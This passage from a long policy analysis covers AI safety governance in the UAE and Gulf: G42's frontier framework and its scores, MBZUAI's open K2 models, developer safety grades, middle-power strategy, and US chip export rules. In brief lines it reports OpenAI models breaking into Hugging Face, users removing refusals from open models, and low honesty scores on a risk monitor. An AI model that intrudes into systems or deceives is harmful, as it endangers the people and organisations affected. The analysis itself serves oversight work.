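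| Part of the policy | G42 | Naver | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 7% | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 18% | 7% | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 8% | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 18% | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| Overall | 24% | 10% | 34% | 33% | 18% |

G42 came third overall and second on governance, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It was also one of three companies to score above 10 per cent for explaining why it had left some risks out.

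However, SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, and Stelling and her co-authors were all at SaferAI when they did the scoring. They disclose this, but a policy written with SaferAI's advice will tend to contain what SaferAI looks for. METR, whose comparison also favours G42, advised on the framework too. Readers can check both organisations' work, because METR quotes the policies at length and SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score. I trust the finding that G42's document is more complete than Naver's, but not its exact place in the ranking.

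G42's score is also low in absolute terms. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, so the vague wording of G42's cyber threshold is normal for the industry.

### What G42 has done since

G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. The first six months were for setting up the board and basic security, and the next six were for expanding safeguards and adversarial testing. The third phase was for continuous improvement and work with outside partners. On that schedule, the third phase would have begun in February 2026, and the first annual review and transparency report were due at about the same time.

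METR's comparison and SaferAI's scores both cover written policies, so neither can establish whether G42 kept to this plan. A useful transparency report would name the models G42 tested, the level it assigned to each and the outside reviewer. Without those details, even a report published on time would reveal little about whether the board had ever delayed or changed a release.

G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard on the same day to put the framework into practice. It was an open platform for measuring how dangerous AI models are in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, using tests built at Inception. The framework sets no threshold for chemistry, so a bad result there would not automatically trigger any action. The easily found coverage of the leaderboard dates from its launch, and it is unclear whether G42 still adds new models, without which a leaderboard quickly loses its value.

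Other organisations in Abu Dhabi did similar work to G42. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi-based LibrAI creates LLM leaderboard for AI safety* describes another safety leaderboard, from LibrAI, which MBZUAI supports. The outlet also reports that Emirati laboratories created tests for Arabic, medical and telecoms models in 2024. The city therefore has people who know how to test models, but a leaderboard doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

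### Who checks the K2 models?

G42's framework is the best-documented safety policy in the Gulf, but it doesn't appear to cover the region's best models, K2 Think V2 and K2 Horizon. G42 wrote the framework for its own models, and these two come from MBZUAI, a separate university that had not signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025. G42's summary of the framework does not mention MBZUAI.

Jais 3 falls awkwardly in between. MBZUAI made it with Inception42, so G42 should apply the framework to it. But all the Jais 3 models build on K2 Horizon, whose weights MBZUAI had published six weeks earlier. If G42's testers had found a dangerous ability in Jais 3 that came from K2 Horizon, withholding Jais 3 would have done little good. Testing for such an ability needed to happen before MBZUAI released K2 Horizon.

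The Institute of Foundation Models compared K2 Horizon's flagship with GLM-5.2, but the scores do not show whether the institute tested for dangerous biological knowledge or hacking ability before publication.

Users can remove the refusals from K2 Think V2 and K2 Horizon, so the institute would need to remove them too before measuring what the models can do. It has the staff and the chips for this. Publishing the method and the overall results, without the dangerous answers, would let others check the work.

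### Chinese promises and practice

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Of the three, only Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitment to publish one.

In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a domestic industry alliance. The commitments include testing models adversarially and setting up safety teams. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework that resembles G42's more closely than these commitments do. It sets "red lines", which a model must not cross, and "yellow lines", which serve as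 early warnings. These lines follow the same basic idea as capability thresholds, but the framework does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety testing. If that is typical, its safety practices have been better than its safety documentation. By contrast, the American company xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and that the final version of August 2025 dropped them.

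Z.ai's delay was only two weeks, and because it was voluntary, the company could skip it next time. A published framework would make it harder to do so quietly. Still, a reader who looked only for published frameworks would have wrongly ranked xAI above Z.ai on this point.

Testing the models avoids some of this problem. Concordia AI's platform monitors models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, and 30 per cent scored below 50, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Those models are now old, but the method works for any developer whose model outsiders can use, whether or not the developer has a policy.

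### Does location predict practice?

The AI Safety Index is the best available test of developers' safety practices, although it includes no developer from the Gulf or South Korea. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public material up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, from countries including the United States, Canada, Britain and China, graded the companies in each area from A to F against an absolute standard. Each company's final score is an average of these grades, with a C worth 2 points and a D worth 1.

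| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | C- |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D- |
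| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The six Western companies average 1.54 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but this gap comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without those three, the Western average drops to 0.77, practically the same as the Chinese one. Being one of the three leading laboratories predicts a decent grade much better than being Western does. Those three have the most money for safety work, face the closest public attention and make the most capable models. Any of these could explain their higher grades, but nine companies are too few to tell which does.

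A developer's location still matters because of the laws that apply there. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to their own initiative, and describes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". It does credit Z.ai with a working incident-response system and Alibaba with being more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Mistral finished last, although it comes from the region with the most extensive AI law.

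The index also partly measures willingness to answer questions, and taking part in the survey is one of its indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey and took the top five places. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it and took the bottom four. A company with good practices has more reason to reply, so this pattern doesn't prove that not replying lowered the grades. But a developer that did careful work in private would score badly.

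Survey answers are also weak evidence of what companies do. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded how far signatories had carried out their Seoul commitments. It relied on companies' own answers when it described a framework as "substantially implemented", and it could not tell how much some other signatories had done.

Meanwhile, according to the web summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the leading laboratories Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model nears a dangerous level, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If G42 still has the halting conditions it published in 2025, its written commitments may now be firmer than those of companies with far more dangerous models.

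We can't tell from the grades how G42 or MBZUAI would do. xAI got a D for its published framework, only slightly better than the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba got without one, so G42 could not expect a good grade just for publishing a policy. It would have the best chance of a better grade if it published the outside reviews it promised. MBZUAI would probably do well for openness about how it builds its models, but the panel would also ask who at MBZUAI can stop a release.

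## Is safety effort better spent on the leading developers or on the newcomers?

Most safety effort should still go to the leading developers. Dangerous abilities appear in their models first, and research on those models often helps everyone else. But so few people work on the safety of Gulf models that the first few dozen to join them could well achieve more in the Gulf than in San Francisco or London. They would be most useful as testers and advisers, because research done elsewhere can't replace testing or advice.

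Some people reject the choice between leading developers and newcomers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wants safety advocates in middle powers to prepare their own countries for AI rather than keep trying to steer American and Chinese developers. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to work together to stop the most dangerous AI development.

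### The case for the leaders

A new danger usually appears in the strongest models first. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in April 2026, and the first open model did so in July. Researchers who understand a danger while only one company's model poses it can develop defences before the ability spreads.

The serious incidents with AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026 also came from American laboratories. In the best-known one, in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. K2 Horizon probably could not have carried out that attack. These disclosures are an uneven sample, though, because American laboratories run more agents and face more pressure to report what goes wrong. The public might never find out if an agent misbehaved inside an Emirati ministry, for example.

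*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the team behind the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal, makes a more theoretical argument. Once AI systems do most AI research, the company with the best system also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. Newcomers would then matter less every year, and the largest risks would depend on a few companies' decisions. Open models have not fallen steadily further behind so far, but Leicht expects them to, because the leading laboratories are restricting access to their best systems and followers will have less to copy.

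Improvements also tend to spread from leaders to followers. The Institute of Foundation Models recruits in Silicon Valley, and an engineer who joins it from a leading laboratory brings that laboratory's safety methods as well as its training methods.

The main weakness of this case is that many capable people have already acted on it. MATS (2026), a fellowship that trains safety researchers, offers mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Another good researcher who joins an established team at one of those companies may only speed up work that would have happened anyway.

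### The case for the newcomers

EA NYU Abu Dhabi, a university effective altruism group, once searched the UAE for people or organisations working on technical AI safety and found none. The guide reporting this is undated but cites a 2021 ranking, so it is probably several years old. Abu Dhabi has since gained at least a few people who build safety tests.

The guide's career advice helps explain why the field was so small. It mostly recommended that students take a doctorate at a top foreign university and that skilled engineers move to countries such as the United States or Britain. It mentioned founding a laboratory in the region only as a harder option, because funding, colleagues and established research groups were all elsewhere. The advice was sensible for each reader, but if all of them had followed it, the UAE would have had nobody in the field.

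Newcomers may also be easier to influence while they are still deciding who can approve a release and what tests a model must pass first. G42 is the best example. METR and SaferAI helped it write a more complete safety framework than most companies have, though they probably gave only a small amount of advice. The same advice would have changed much less at Anthropic, which already had a detailed policy. MBZUAI would be an obvious developer to advise next.

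However, the results of safety work at G42 are so far only on paper, and good safety habits at MBZUAI would prevent little harm while its models trail other open models. Work there is best seen as preparation in case an Emirati model becomes the leading open model.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on. Let R be an area's share of the total risk, T the tractability (how readily work there reduces the risk), and E the number of people already working on it. Suppose returns diminish so that each doubling of E brings the same benefit. The total benefit then grows as R × T × ln(E), and one more person adds about

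R × T ÷ E

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates.

| | Leading developers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk (R) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tractability (T) | 1 | 0.5 |
| People already at work (E) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Value of one more person, in thousandths | 0.95 | 2.5 |

One more person working on safety does 2.6 times as much good at the newcomers as at the leading developers, although the newcomers account for a twentieth of the risk and are half as easy to help. That advantage disappears once the number of people working on the newcomers rises from 10 to 26, so these numbers justify moving 16 people, not half the field.

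The result is also sensitive to tractability. If Emirati officials mostly ignored outside advice and T were 0.1, the newcomers' value would drop to 0.5, below the leaders' value. Tractability is especially hard to guess in Abu Dhabi, where the effect of advice depends on whether it reaches one of a few people.

The formula also fails when almost nobody is at work, because the value it gives for the next person grows without limit as E approaches zero. In reality, a lone researcher in Abu Dhabi without colleagues, funding or access to unreleased models might achieve very little. Returns probably rise until a team is large enough to function, then diminish.

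So far the calculation treats the two kinds of work as separate. Suppose instead that a fraction s of the work on leading models also makes newcomers' models safer. The newcomers then benefit from the equivalent of 10 + 1,000s people, and one more person working on them adds

0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 1,000s)

One more person working on the leaders adds 0.95 ÷ 1,000, plus s times the newcomers' figure.

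| Share of leaders' work that transfers (s) | One more person on leaders, in thousandths | One more person on newcomers, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Safety effort becomes better spent on the leading developers once just 1.6 per cent of the work on their models transfers to the newcomers. At that point, the thousand people working on leading models already do the equivalent of 16 people's work for the newcomers, enough to make up for their shortage of safety work.

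How much one developer's safety work helps another depends heavily on the kind of work. A published training method that makes models more honest can help MBZUAI as much as it helps OpenAI, if MBZUAI adopts it. A system that monitors customers' requests helps MBZUAI much less, because most of its models run on other people's machines.

### Should middle powers concentrate on themselves?

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Anton Leicht, January 2026) argues that safety advocates outside the United States and China have chosen the wrong target. They assume that the critical risks come from AI development in those two countries, so they try to get their own governments to pressure American and Chinese companies. Leicht thinks this has largely failed and will get harder.

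Governments usually influence foreign developers through access to their markets. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and it may change how it builds models for everyone. Leicht argues that this works best when few people are paying attention and mid-level officials can negotiate the details. But AI is now a leading political subject, and if a European rule became too burdensome, an American company could ask Washington to threaten retaliation. He accepts that the EU's code of practice is an effective way to implement its safety rules, but he doubts that anybody will enforce it once doing so risks retaliation.

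He also thinks the strategy does damage. It lets opponents in the United States dismiss safety as a European import, and it makes advocates at home look willing to use their country's limited bargaining power for the rest of the world's benefit.

Leicht would have them work on three dangers that their own governments already have reason to fear:

- Criminals may use AI against rich countries with weak defences. A government that can't regulate the models would have to pay for protection, and other countries could use the same technology.
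- Income may move from local workers to American AI companies. Washington can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power may not be able to.
- Uneven access to powerful AI could start wars, or lead a desperate country to cut off part of the chip supply chain.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related economic argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

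The warning about misuse applies well to the Gulf. The UAE wants AI agents to run half of its federal services, according to *Scaling AI Agents Safely*, an event announcement from the local group AI Safety UAE. An attacker could disrupt those services whether the agents ran on K2 Horizon or on an American model. The economic warning applies less well, because Emirati funds own shares in the companies that would profit.

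Leicht's main objection is also much weaker when applied to Abu Dhabi. He criticises attempts to steer foreign developers, but the UAE has developers of its own. Someone who advises MBZUAI on testing doesn't need leverage over Washington and isn't asking the Emirati government to sacrifice its interests for the world's benefit.

*Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, a Canadian's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the essay as persuasive and as offering a way to contribute without winning a competitive job at an American organisation. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI safety in Nigeria, agreed that national interest was the right starting point. Nigerian officials find talk of human extinction remote, but they respond at once to the fear that foreign companies will take the profits and leave Nigeria with the disruption.

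Oladimeji disagreed that advocates must choose between national interest and global risk, arguing that a policymaker who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians and will also be more useful in negotiations at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Oladimeji added that Leicht's advice suits countries with strong institutions, whereas Nigeria first has to be admitted to the meetings where others make the rules.

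This reply is convincing for education, since the same course can serve both purposes, but less so for political capital. If the UAE can ask Washington for only one favour, it will probably ask for more chips rather than a safety concession.

Franklin (2026) doesn't address Leicht but is more hopeful about the same politics. Relations between the United States and its allies have worsened, so China has less reason to treat those allies as extensions of American policy. Franklin wants middle powers to make safety rules mandatory for every developer in their markets, and to set up procedures with China and the United States for handling AI incidents. If China accepted some limits, cautious American companies could more easily argue that safety doesn't have to mean losing the race.

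Leicht's objections apply directly to Franklin's market rules, but hardly at all to the incident procedures, which wouldn't stop an American company from building anything. Franklin concedes that much of the argument rests on hope.

### Could middle powers stop the race together?

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from Conjecture and ControlAI, argues that middle powers should restrain the superpowers jointly because none can do so alone. A middle power that can neither win nor stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities, may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager". Even a loyal ally loses this bet if the winner can't control the AI it has built.

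The proposed agreement would take effect only when its signatories represent at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at once to spread any retaliation across the group. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

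Leicht praises the plan's honesty about what stopping superintelligence would take, but thinks no government would agree to it. The plan has no way out once begun, its members have very different politics, and each could gain a great deal by defecting. Governments that are short of money and worried about their own security would distrust advisers who asked them to take such a risk for the world. Americans would see the plan as an attempt to regulate their economy without their votes. He also says the plan threatens to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. The plan's own summary doesn't list sabotage among the penalties, although the right of self-defence could cover it.

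The 20 per cent trigger partly answers the objection about defection, because early members give up little until the group is large enough to matter. But once the penalties begin to hurt, Washington could still tempt a member to leave by offering it cheap access to chips and models. The population requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other very large countries.

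The UAE would be among the countries least willing to join. Its AI plans depend on American chips, its funds own part of OpenAI, and the agreement would also limit its own developers. Gulf membership would barely change the coalition's share of world population or GDP, so campaigners for this plan would do better to start with India or the EU.

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, has written that a single country could once conceivably have led such an effort, but he now finds this close to inconceivable. His colleague Alex Amadori, who works at ControlAI, doubts that the alternatives are better. In *The Three Filters*, written in a personal capacity, he argues that almost every plan to survive superintelligence fails, and he includes technical safety research among the reassuring ideas he examines. If he is right, moving researchers between San Francisco and Abu Dhabi would change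 very little.

Middle powers could also use their leverage to make a smaller demand. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that they first preserve as much economic and military power as they can, mainly by securing access to frontier AI. They could then demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush them. A company could agree to that without halting its research, though someone would have to check that the model behaved that way.

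Leicht accepts some limits. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, he considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to apply. He prefers a ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve their own successors, because governments could hardly monitor such loops.

### What if middle powers built a frontier model themselves?

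In June 2026 the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity. Foreign customers lost access as well. In response, Leicht (2026) worked out in *The Moonshot* what a group of democracies would need to build their own frontier model. He roughly estimates that it would cost $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
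|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, installed in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing power until those are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters on side | 80 |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht admits that some of the figures are speculative and that he isn't an expert on chips or data centres. The number of chips is about 86 times the number the United States authorised for G42 in November 2025.

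Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that even this budget would be enough. Five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, which no group of middle powers could match. Leicht answers that those companies need most of their data centres to serve customers, whereas his project could spend its first years mainly on research. His argument is reasonable for building one frontier model, but much less so for keeping up afterwards.

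The Gulf states would not be full members. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join. Other countries could contribute money in return for guaranteed access, but without full votes. The UAE could afford that, and it is planning a five-gigawatt campus, close to the five or six gigawatts the project would need. However, the UAE would be paying for a model it did not control, and it can already buy shares in OpenAI on similar terms.

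Such a project would create another frontier developer. It would be trying to catch up within about two years while Washington tried to slow it down, which would make careful testing harder. Leicht's budget has no separate item for safety research or evaluation. But he would place a senior official from each country between the project and its governments, with a team modelled on the British task force that became the first AI safety institute. The project would also face less pressure to sell products early. It might turn out more careful than xAI and less careful than Anthropic, but we can't tell from the design alone.

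In his January essay, Leicht criticised safety advocates for opposing new developers merely because the race might gain another competitor. The criticism is fair for a model like K2 Horizon, which adds little risk, but much weaker for a project intended to reach the frontier, where an extra competitor could push all the others to move faster.

A cheaper option would be for middle powers to pool their money and talent in a shared open model one or two steps behind the leaders, which Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends to keep the market competitive. Leicht sees little point in this as insurance, because a follower can't copy the best American models if the United States restricts access to them, and importing them is cheaper if it doesn't.

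In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he raised the safety objection that an open model that stayed four months behind would put American defenders "on a clock", since terrorists and hostile states would get every dangerous ability four months after it first appeared. But Chinese open models already impose such a deadline. A shared model would shorten it only if it were better than the Chinese ones at something dangerous, which a well-funded coalition might well achieve.

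Leicht doesn't expect the $500 billion project to happen, and the podcast's summary overstates his support when it says he thinks middle powers should build their own frontier models. In the interview he was "not sold" on it and still preferred deals in which countries host data centres in return for access to American models. He said the UAE had been in no position to ask for guaranteed access, because even getting permission to import the chips was contentious. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls the essay the best on its subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. That danger is smaller for safety work, because testing an Emirati model costs far less than building a frontier one.

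### The answer depends on the kind of effort

Technical research should stay concentrated on the leading models. Its results generally apply to other models, and some dangerous behaviour can't be studied in weaker models because they don't show it yet. K2 Horizon's openness makes it useful for some of this research too, but researchers don't need to be in Abu Dhabi to study it. Safeguards in Arabic are an exception, because the work requires people who can judge answers in Arabic.

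Evaluation staff are more useful to the newcomers than to the leading developers. Test questions can be reused in other countries, but a result for Claude doesn't show what K2 Horizon can do. Someone has to test each important model, preferably before its weights are public. A team of five to ten people could probably do this for the few large models that the Gulf produces each year, if MBZUAI and G42 gave them early access and let them publish their findings. Without those two conditions, the same people would be more useful at an institute that already has access to the leading laboratories.

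Policy advice transfers least of all, because an adviser has to know who makes the decisions. In *UAE Representative*, an undated job advertisement, for example, the Future of Life Institute sought a consultant in Abu Dhabi, fluent in Arabic and English, to prepare recommendations on AI safety and present them to the government. The consultant was to pay particular attention to the national security establishment, which the institute considered very influential in decisions about AI risk.

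Private advice is probably the only kind that can work in the UAE. According to the AI Now Institute, an Emirati newspaper owned by a deputy prime minister's company lost most of its staff after reporting on fuel prices, so a press campaign against a careless release has little chance. But an adviser who depends on official goodwill may hesitate to deliver bad news. Foreign funding and a job to return to abroad would make it easier to speak frankly.

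Local training has begun, mostly in Dubai. AI Safety UAE (2026) recorded 68 people at its January meetup. The group held a showcase of technical projects in April (AI Safety UAE, *AI Safety Technical Showcase*), and 31 people signed up for a May meeting on how to monitor computing power. In July, 153 people registered for a session on AI agents, which the group ran with a government body at Emirates Towers (Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, *Scaling AI Agents Safely*, 2026). A separate evening of talks drew 167 people (BlueDot Impact, *AI Safety Talks*).

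That is a lot of interest for a country where EA NYU Abu Dhabi once found no safety researchers. But attending a two-hour event doesn't teach someone to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The meetings have also been in Dubai, while MBZUAI, G42 and TII are all in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI trains its own researchers and now has a fellowship that sends promising Emiratis to leading institutions abroad and prepares them for academic posts at home. The fellowship covers AI in general, but a few places for safety researchers would be easy to add.

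Other cities have gone further. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* (2026) describes a residential programme from September to December, with mentors from Oxford and from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities. Fellows receive S$5,000 a month, and each project can get up to US$30,000 of computing power. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) reports that local organisers in South Africa ran a similar fellowship with foreign money and research supervision.

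Singapore is the better model for the Gulf, because it brings Chinese and Western researchers together in a place where both can work. Funding a Gulf fellowship would not be a problem. MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month and provides another $8,000 a month for computing, so 20 fellows on its ten-week programme would cost about $600,000, plus housing, travel and staff. Finding mentors would be harder, and finding jobs for the graduates would be hardest. Unless MBZUAI, G42 or the government hires safety staff, the best graduates will leave, as the student guide advised.

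## What can chip export controls do about safety in the Gulf?

Because the Gulf's AI plans depend on American chips, the US government could require developers there to be careful, while an adviser or tester in Abu Dhabi can only ask them to. So far it has used this leverage mainly to keep chips, and the computing power they provide, away from China. Its chip rules for the Gulf don't require anyone to test a model before release.

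Washington could add a safety requirement to its conditions for exporting chips. The best opportunity comes in April 2027, when G42's permission to buy chips without a licence expires. Washington could probably enforce a modest condition, such as early access for outside testers. A threat to cut off chips over a dangerous model would be less credible, and it would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

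### How an export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the intended use.

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Chips usually work faster with shorter numbers, so BIS counts the highest score. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and multiplying 2,500 by 16 gives a score of 40,000. In 4-bit arithmetic it performs about 15,000 trillion, which gives a score of 60,000. The strictest category of chips starts at 4,800.

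BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains America's closest partners in export control. The D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns, such as missile technology (D:4), or that are under an American arms embargo (D:5, which includes China).

A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Dubai. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent. An exporter may also need a licence if it knows that a customer will use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, so an exporter can't safely ignore warning signs.

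A licence permits a particular transaction, and BIS can attach conditions to it. These can require the buyer to guard the building, restrict who logs in and report where the chips are. A company that breaks such a condition breaks American law. If the buyer doesn't need a licence, BIS loses its usual way of imposing these conditions.

### From licences to a list of trusted buyers

In October 2023 BIS extended its licensing requirement for AI chips to many more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both in group D:4. The US government feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

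The Biden administration went much further in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and extended licensing for the most advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, could buy limited quantities, and data-centre operators could buy more if they joined a special programme. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), a trade law firm, wrote that buyers could get access to chips and models if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". These mainly concerned data-centre security.

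The rule also introduced a control on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, 2025). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight ones. It would not have covered K2 Horizon, which has open weights and did not exceed the compute threshold. The control was meant to limit where companies could send the most powerful closed models, and it included no test of whether a model was safe.

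Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The security duties for the data-centre programme would have begun in January 2026, so they never applied. BIS formally withdrew the whole rule in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

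Gulf buyers therefore returned to the older licensing system. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor them continuously, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). The UAE had reportedly replaced Chinese systems, removed Chinese staff and sold related holdings. Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025) noted that nobody had disclosed what Saudi Arabia had agreed to.

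The UAE got much better terms for AI chips in July 2026, largely because it supported the U.S. war in Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the country had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. An American official said this showed the UAE was a reliable ally. The reported reasons do not include better testing of Emirati models.

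### Who can buy without a licence

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Most countries in A:5 can receive advanced chips without a licence, but chips for the UAE still need one unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

| Recipient of Nvidia's top chips | Individual licence needed? |
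|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | no |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | no, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI in the UAE | no |
| MGX | yes, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications |
| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | yes, unless the Commerce Department adds them to the list |
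| Humain in Saudi Arabia | yes |
| QAI, Qatar's state AI company | yes, but Washington has agreed to authorise up to 100,000 chips by the end of 2028 |
| A Chinese-owned company in the Gulf | yes |

MBZUAI isn't named on the list, and the rule leaves open whether a state-founded university counts as a government agency. State-owned corporations and organisations that depend on government grants don't count as one. But MBZUAI could rent time on G42's machines, because the American limits on remote access target companies from China and other embargoed countries. The list therefore restricts ownership of the chips more than their use for training models.

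Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role. BIS will consider the applicant's record and its ability to comply with export rules. It doesn't have to ask what models the applicant trains or how the applicant tests them.

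The exemption doesn't free approved buyers from the rules on prohibited users and uses, so G42 still can't pass chips to a Chinese company or knowingly help to develop weapons of mass destruction. But the July rule also makes it easier for the Emirati government to obtain some goods that BIS controls for "crime control" reasons, partly to protect human rights. The rule may therefore have slightly increased the risk of misuse by the state.

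Saudi Arabia still needs American approval for each chip purchase. Humain announced a larger deal with Nvidia in October 2026, but The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says such plans depend on export approvals. Most of the capacity planned for 2027 is for an unnamed American customer. In November, BIS kept its licensing requirement for countries in group D:4, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Saudi Arabia is still in that group.

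Qatar reached its own agreement that month. Besides the chips for QAI, the US government agreed to authorise up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, but lists none on model testing. The US government therefore has more opportunities to set conditions in Riyadh and Doha than in Abu Dhabi, although the developer that most needs testing is in Abu Dhabi.

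### G42's own security system

G42 calls its system for meeting American requirements the Regulated Technology Environment. It is supposed to ensure that only approved people can access the chips, in person or over a network. The assurance agreement behind it dates from Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, when the companies gave security commitments to the American and Emirati governments.

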